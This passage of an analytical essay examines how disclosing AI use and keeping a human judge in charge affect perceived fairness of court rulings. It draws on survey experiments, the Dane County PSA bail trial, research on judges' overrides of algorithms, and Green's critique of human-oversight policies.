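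Judges have never had to disclose most of their other sources of help. Flanagan and colleagues point to research suggesting that busy judges' chambers rely on anonymously written Wikipedia articles without saying so. It would be odd to require disclosure for a legal research tool but not for Wikipedia, though courts could also be consistent by disclosing both, at least when a ruling adopts the source's analysis.

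A standard notice on every ruling, such as "The court may have used AI in preparing this decision," would probably be the worst compromise. It would raise all the suspicion that disclosure brings without helping the losing party see what to challenge. A specific statement is more useful. The judge in the burglary case could write that an AI tool found two of the precedents and that the judge read both, or that the tool proposed the reasons for release and the judge adopted them. The experiments on gentler wording suggest that such detail would not remove the penalty, but those experiments weren't about judges, and a losing party could at least act on the information.

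The argument for disclosure is therefore strong when a ruling adopts a reason, definition or passage of analysis that AI supplied, because a party might win an appeal by showing that the AI's contribution is wrong. The argument is weak when AI only corrected spelling or found cases that the judge then read, because the parties can read those cases too. A rule based on this distinction would require disclosure in more of the situations that matter to the parties than California's rule does, but the judges it covers would lose some trust.

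## Does keeping a human judge in charge restore trust, and does it matter how closely the judge reviews?

When a court discloses that it used AI, adding that a human judge made the final decision seems to reassure the public. People think a procedure is less fair when an algorithm decides alone, but putting a judge in charge of the algorithm removes most or all of that loss in perceived fairness, even when the judge's review is brief. The evidence is mixed on whether judges actually catch the algorithm's mistakes.

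### The fairness gap

The human-AI fairness gap is the difference between the fairness ratings people give a human decision-maker and an algorithm that decides alone. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured it in two experiments with American participants in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Each participant read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. In every version, either a human or an algorithm, described as highly competent, ruled against him. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

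The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human in the first experiment (1,710 people) and 0.58 points lower in the second (5,086 people, all of whom read the bail story). The published standard errors imply that individual ratings in the second experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the gap in that experiment was about 0.33 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

In the second experiment, giving John a hearing also raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points, and using a method of deciding that he could follow step by step raised them by 0.30. Together, these gains roughly equal the fairness gap between the human judge and the algorithm. An algorithm that hears John and decides in a way he can follow should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither, but the gap would return if the human judge did both too.

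Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of that preference than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the decision-maker understood his perspective. If people prefer human judges largely because they expect them to be thorough, a judge who barely looks at a case should not restore much perceived fairness.

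### Adding a judge to the algorithm

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that earlier paper, reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. In some versions an algorithm decided alone, in others a human judge decided without software, and in the hybrid versions a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. In the human and hybrid versions, the judge's review was either thorough or brief.

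The algorithm alone again seemed less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the judge's review was minimal.

The experiments were big enough to make this convincing. If each of the five versions had the same number of readers, about 1,530, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be

1.96 × √(2/1530) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

If the gap was as large as in 2022 and adding a judge had left a third of it, the experiments would probably have detected what remained. Demir and colleagues' much smaller experiment found the same pattern but could have missed a remaining gap nearly as large as the original.

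The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the first experiment, Black participants saw less difference between a human court and an algorithmic one than White participants did, according to the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025). Black participants also rated hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), an announcement of a talk on both experiments.

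One explanation, which the experiments don't establish, is that a human judge reassures people only to the extent that they trust human judges. Someone who expects both the judge and the software to be biased has little reason to feel better when the judge reviews the software's advice. Whatever the cause, human review may reassure the public as a whole but do less for some of the people with most reason to worry about the possible racial bias mentioned in the *Loomis* warnings.

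Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight by a person makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the public trusts a brief review as much as a thorough one, concern for public opinion gives a court no reason to spend the extra time on a thorough review.

### When depth of review matters

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers found that people do notice how much work the human does. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 American online workers about public officials' decisions on where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

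| Procedure | All settings | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human always does a full analysis and also sees the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes does an analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm decides alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

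A human who always did a full analysis with an algorithm's help got the highest ratings, 0.31 points above a human working alone (d of about 0.20) and 0.36 above a human who usually relied on the algorithm. Overall, the human who usually relied on the algorithm was not rated significantly lower than the one working alone. In school admissions, however, the human who usually relied on the algorithm was rated significantly less fair, by 0.29 points.

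The policing results are different because participants rated police officers deciding alone no fairer than the algorithm, so they had no reason to think an officer's involvement would make a decision fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses of authority, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. School admissions may be closer to a court's work, because the decision-makers assess individual people and the public seems to trust them. If so, a respected institution such as a court could lose some of its perceived fairness by leaving most of a decision to software.

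Depth of review mattered in this experiment but not in the later one, perhaps because the two defined low involvement differently. The low-involvement official in 2023 often did not analyze the case, whereas the low-involvement judge in 2026 briefly reviewed it. People may care a lot about whether a person has looked at a case and much less about how long the review took. Participants in 2026 also rated only one version each. Someone who reads about a brief review, with no thorough review to compare it with, may not realize how little the judge did.

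Another possibility is that any human review leaves room for mercy. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), players in a game faced punishment from either a human or an algorithm. They generally found the two about equally fair, but thought the human fairer when the human chose a milder penalty. A judge who looks at a recommendation for only a minute can still soften it. This can't be the full explanation, since the fairness gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* appeared even though John always lost.

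How closely a judge reviews the advice may matter more once someone has been hurt. Mock jurors were harder on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after reading the scan once than on one who had read it twice. Readers in Ozer and colleagues' study blamed the judge more if they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. People may accept a quick review as fair when they hear about the procedure, then condemn the same review after a robbery. No experiment has followed the same readers from before the harm to after it, but a court that relies on brief review should not assume that its good ratings would last after a scandal.

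### Why do some studies find a cost?

Fine and colleagues found that people thought slightly less of a judge who consulted AI than of one who relied on expertise. The table compares their result with the others in standard deviations because the scales differ.

| Study | How the human used AI | Perceived fairness compared with a human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Always did a full analysis as well | 0.20 higher |
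| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Usually relied on the algorithm | 0.03 lower (not significant) |
| Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues | Reviewed its recommendation | No remaining gap |
| Demir and colleagues | Decided jointly with it | Similar |
| Fine and colleagues | Consulted it and also used expertise | 0.19 lower |

Other work also suggests that assistance from an algorithm makes a human's decisions seem slightly less fair or no less fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Simmons (2018) in which 600 people rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not a "computer program" had assisted the judge. They also cite one by Nagtegaal (2021), in which a human and algorithm together scored between the human alone and the algorithm alone, but not significantly below the human. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes another study in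 which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones.

Small samples could explain why Demir and colleagues, and perhaps Simmons, found no loss. The 2026 result, a penalty of 0.19 standard deviations, is too large to explain this way because it is nearly three times the margin of error calculated above.

The wording is a better explanation. The high-involvement official in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* does the same full analysis as the official who works alone, and also gets a prediction. In Fine and colleagues' stories, only the judge without AI relied fully on expertise, so readers may have seen the software as partly replacing the judge's skill. They may welcome AI as an addition to a judge's work but dislike it as a substitute.

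The fairness experiments also measure views of a procedure, while the largest loss in Fine and colleagues' study was in word choice. Someone can think a hybrid procedure is perfectly fair and still admire the judge a little less. If people do respond this way, keeping a judge in charge protects the court's reputation better than the judge's.

### What the judge adds: the Dane County trial

Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment preferred a human who did a full analysis with an algorithm's help, partly because they expected this arrangement to be the most accurate. They rated its accuracy at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for a human alone and 4.8 for the algorithm alone. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, much of the arrangement's fairness advantage over a human alone disappeared. The belief that it is more accurate is sensible, and it can be checked against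 a randomized trial in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every eligible case at the first hearing after an arrest, from the middle of 2017 until the end of 2019. A clerk had already numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA only if the number ended in an even digit. This made the two groups of cases alike apart from whether the judge received the score.

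The PSA gives each person a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. A fixed rule turned these into a recommendation:

- a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no payment, if both scores were 4 or lower and there was no flag;
- cash bail of $1,000 or more if either score was 6 or there was a flag;
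- a smaller amount of cash bail in the remaining cases.

The court commissioners who make these decisions may use the scores but need not follow the recommendations, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. The arrangement was therefore a hybrid procedure much like the ones in the survey experiments.

The first year of data covered 1,891 people.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
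|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily produce any of these differences. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for violent crime and 4 for everything else. A judge who saw the PSA ordered almost exactly as many releases without cash bail as one who didn't.

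Average decisions could be the same with and without the PSA even if it shifted decisions in opposite directions for different groups. Women got a signature bond in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, while men got one in 74% of cases without it and 72% with it. Imai and colleagues report what they call suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient to women and harsher to risky men. That description seems right given how few women were in the trial.

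*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in roughly 30% of cases. Not all of these were overrides, because in some the judge never saw the PSA. But they do show that the judge was not simply approving the software's output.

Whether the PSA made the judge more accurate is harder to establish. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose that a judge can make two kinds of error:

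- a miss, which is a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime;
- needless cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond.

Misses are visible. Let P be the share of people who would commit a crime if they got a signature bond. Any of them who are not misses must have got cash bail, so

needless cash bail = all cash bail − (P − misses).

P is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were assigned at random, so it cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other. Misses fell from 22.4% of cases without the PSA to 21.3% with it, a drop of 1.1 points. Cash bail rose from 25.2% to 25.6%, an increase of 0.4 points. Needless cash bail therefore fell by 0.7 points (0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7). Total errors fell by just under 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

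The trial thus provides no good evidence that showing a judge the PSA improves accuracy, though it can't rule out a modest gain or loss. This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, considers only new crimes, and assumes that the PSA affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's recommendations alone erred more often than the judges did. Since a judge and the PSA are both right or both wrong when they agree, the judges must have been right more often than the PSA in the cases where they disagreed. Imai and colleagues also conclude that the recommendations may be too severe, unless one thinks a new crime is much worse than a needlessly harsh decision.

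So in Dane County the public would have been right to want a human in charge of the algorithm but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong to expect the two together to do better than the human alone. The data are early and come from one county, and the first hearing didn't fully determine who went free, since some people could pay the cash bail. The effect on decisions, at least, is fairly typical, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find in their review that decision aids have had modest effects on judges at most.

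### Are overrides any good?

A judge who often overrides an algorithm is clearly exercising some independence, but that alone doesn't make the decisions better. Suppose that a judge overrides a share r of an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendations, and that a share q of those overrides correct a mistake. The rest introduce one. Compared with following every recommendation, accuracy changes by

r × (2q − 1).

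If a judge overrides 30% of a tool's recommendations, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points when 60% of the overrides are right and falls by 6 points when only 40% are. Random overrides reduce accuracy most when the tool is good. If 70% of its recommendations are right, a random override corrects a mistake only 30% of the time, and overriding 30% of cases lowers accuracy from 70% to 58%.

Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges suggests that many overrides are of this kind. In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The researchers found some evidence that these judges made better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic recent events.

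This seems to conflict with the results from Dane County, where the human judge did better than the recommendations. Both findings can be true because a recommendation combines an estimate of risk with a cut-off. If the cut-off is too strict, a judge can improve on the recommendations simply by being more lenient to everyone, without being any better at telling who is dangerous. A fair test of that ability would compare the judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people.

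It would also help to know what information the judge had. In Dane County, judges had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, but the researchers could not see much of this. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a different randomized trial of the PSA, in which the researchers could observe everything available to the judge. Such data should make it easier to tell whether an override reflects better information or only noise.

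Overrides can also be biased. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation when this hurt Black defendants or helped White ones. Human involvement can therefore add unfairness that the algorithm didn't have, even while it makes the procedure look fairer.

The survey experiments treat "a human judge" as a single category, but in Angelova and colleagues' data, a minority of judges improve on the algorithm and a large majority make things worse when they override it. Members of the public who feel reassured by a judge's final say have no way to tell which kind of judge they have.

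### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues against relying on human oversight in general. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at recognizing which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong and their corrections often add new errors. He also argues that the requirement reassures everyone anyway, so governments can adopt tools that would be hard to defend on their own merits, and the agencies and vendors responsible for a bad tool can blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. That person would be in something like Elish's moral crumple zone.

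In the 2026 hybrid experiments, a brief review satisfied most participants as well as a thorough one did, which is good evidence for the reassurance in Green's second step. The experiments don't show that courts exploit this. The evidence for his first step varies by place. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied fit it, but in Dane County the judge corrected the tool to some extent.

Dane County's use of the PSA fits Green's worry better. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, told interested parties that the county would provide the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later. The county therefore extended the tool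 before it had the final results of its own experiment. It may have had good reasons, and the early findings gave no cause for alarm, but it is easier to extend an unproven tool when a human can always ignore it.

Judges can answer Green's argument in a way many other overseers can't, because a judge is a named official who must give reasons and whose decisions the losing side can appeal. If a judge adopts a bad recommendation, someone has to defend that decision in public, which no algorithm can do. *Loomis* relies on this accountability when it requires independent reasons for a sentence. Having to explain a decision may also make the judge think harder about it.

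This is a strong reply to the claim that human oversight is empty, but it doesn't show that oversight corrects errors. A reason can be as short as "flight risk", which was enough to override a recommendation in Kentucky. A judge can also accept the advice first and find reasons for it afterwards, and the written decision would look the same as if the reasons had come first. Even a judge who gives honest reasons may make overrides that are no better than chance.

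Appeals have a different weakness, in that they are good at finding a mistake of law in one case but not a statistical mistake spread over thousands. If a tool's cut-off is too strict, each person it affects has only a slightly worse chance of release than they should. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, and an appeal judge would probably uphold it. Somebody has to look at all the decisions together to see the problem.

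Green proposes an alternative, institutional oversight, to address this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence and approve or reject them. This process could supplement the judge's duty to give reasons, because a defendant wants to know why the judge made a particular decision and the public needs to know whether judges make good decisions with the tool.

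The survey experiments measure how much fairer a procedure seems when a human has the last word. They don't measure whether the judge exercises the responsibility that comes with having the last word, which depends on whether the judge looks at evidence the tool didn't have, could realistically reach a different decision, and improves on the tool when overriding it. A court can gain trust without meeting any of these conditions, and a judge who meets them all gains no extra trust if nobody can see the difference.

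Courts could publish how often judges override a tool, whether the overrides are harsher or more lenient, and, with methods like those of Angelova and colleagues, how accurate they are. These figures might well change opinions, as error rates did in Bernstein and colleagues' radiology study. But a court whose judges override badly would have little reason to publish them, since the public already seems satisfied to be told that a judge makes the final decision.
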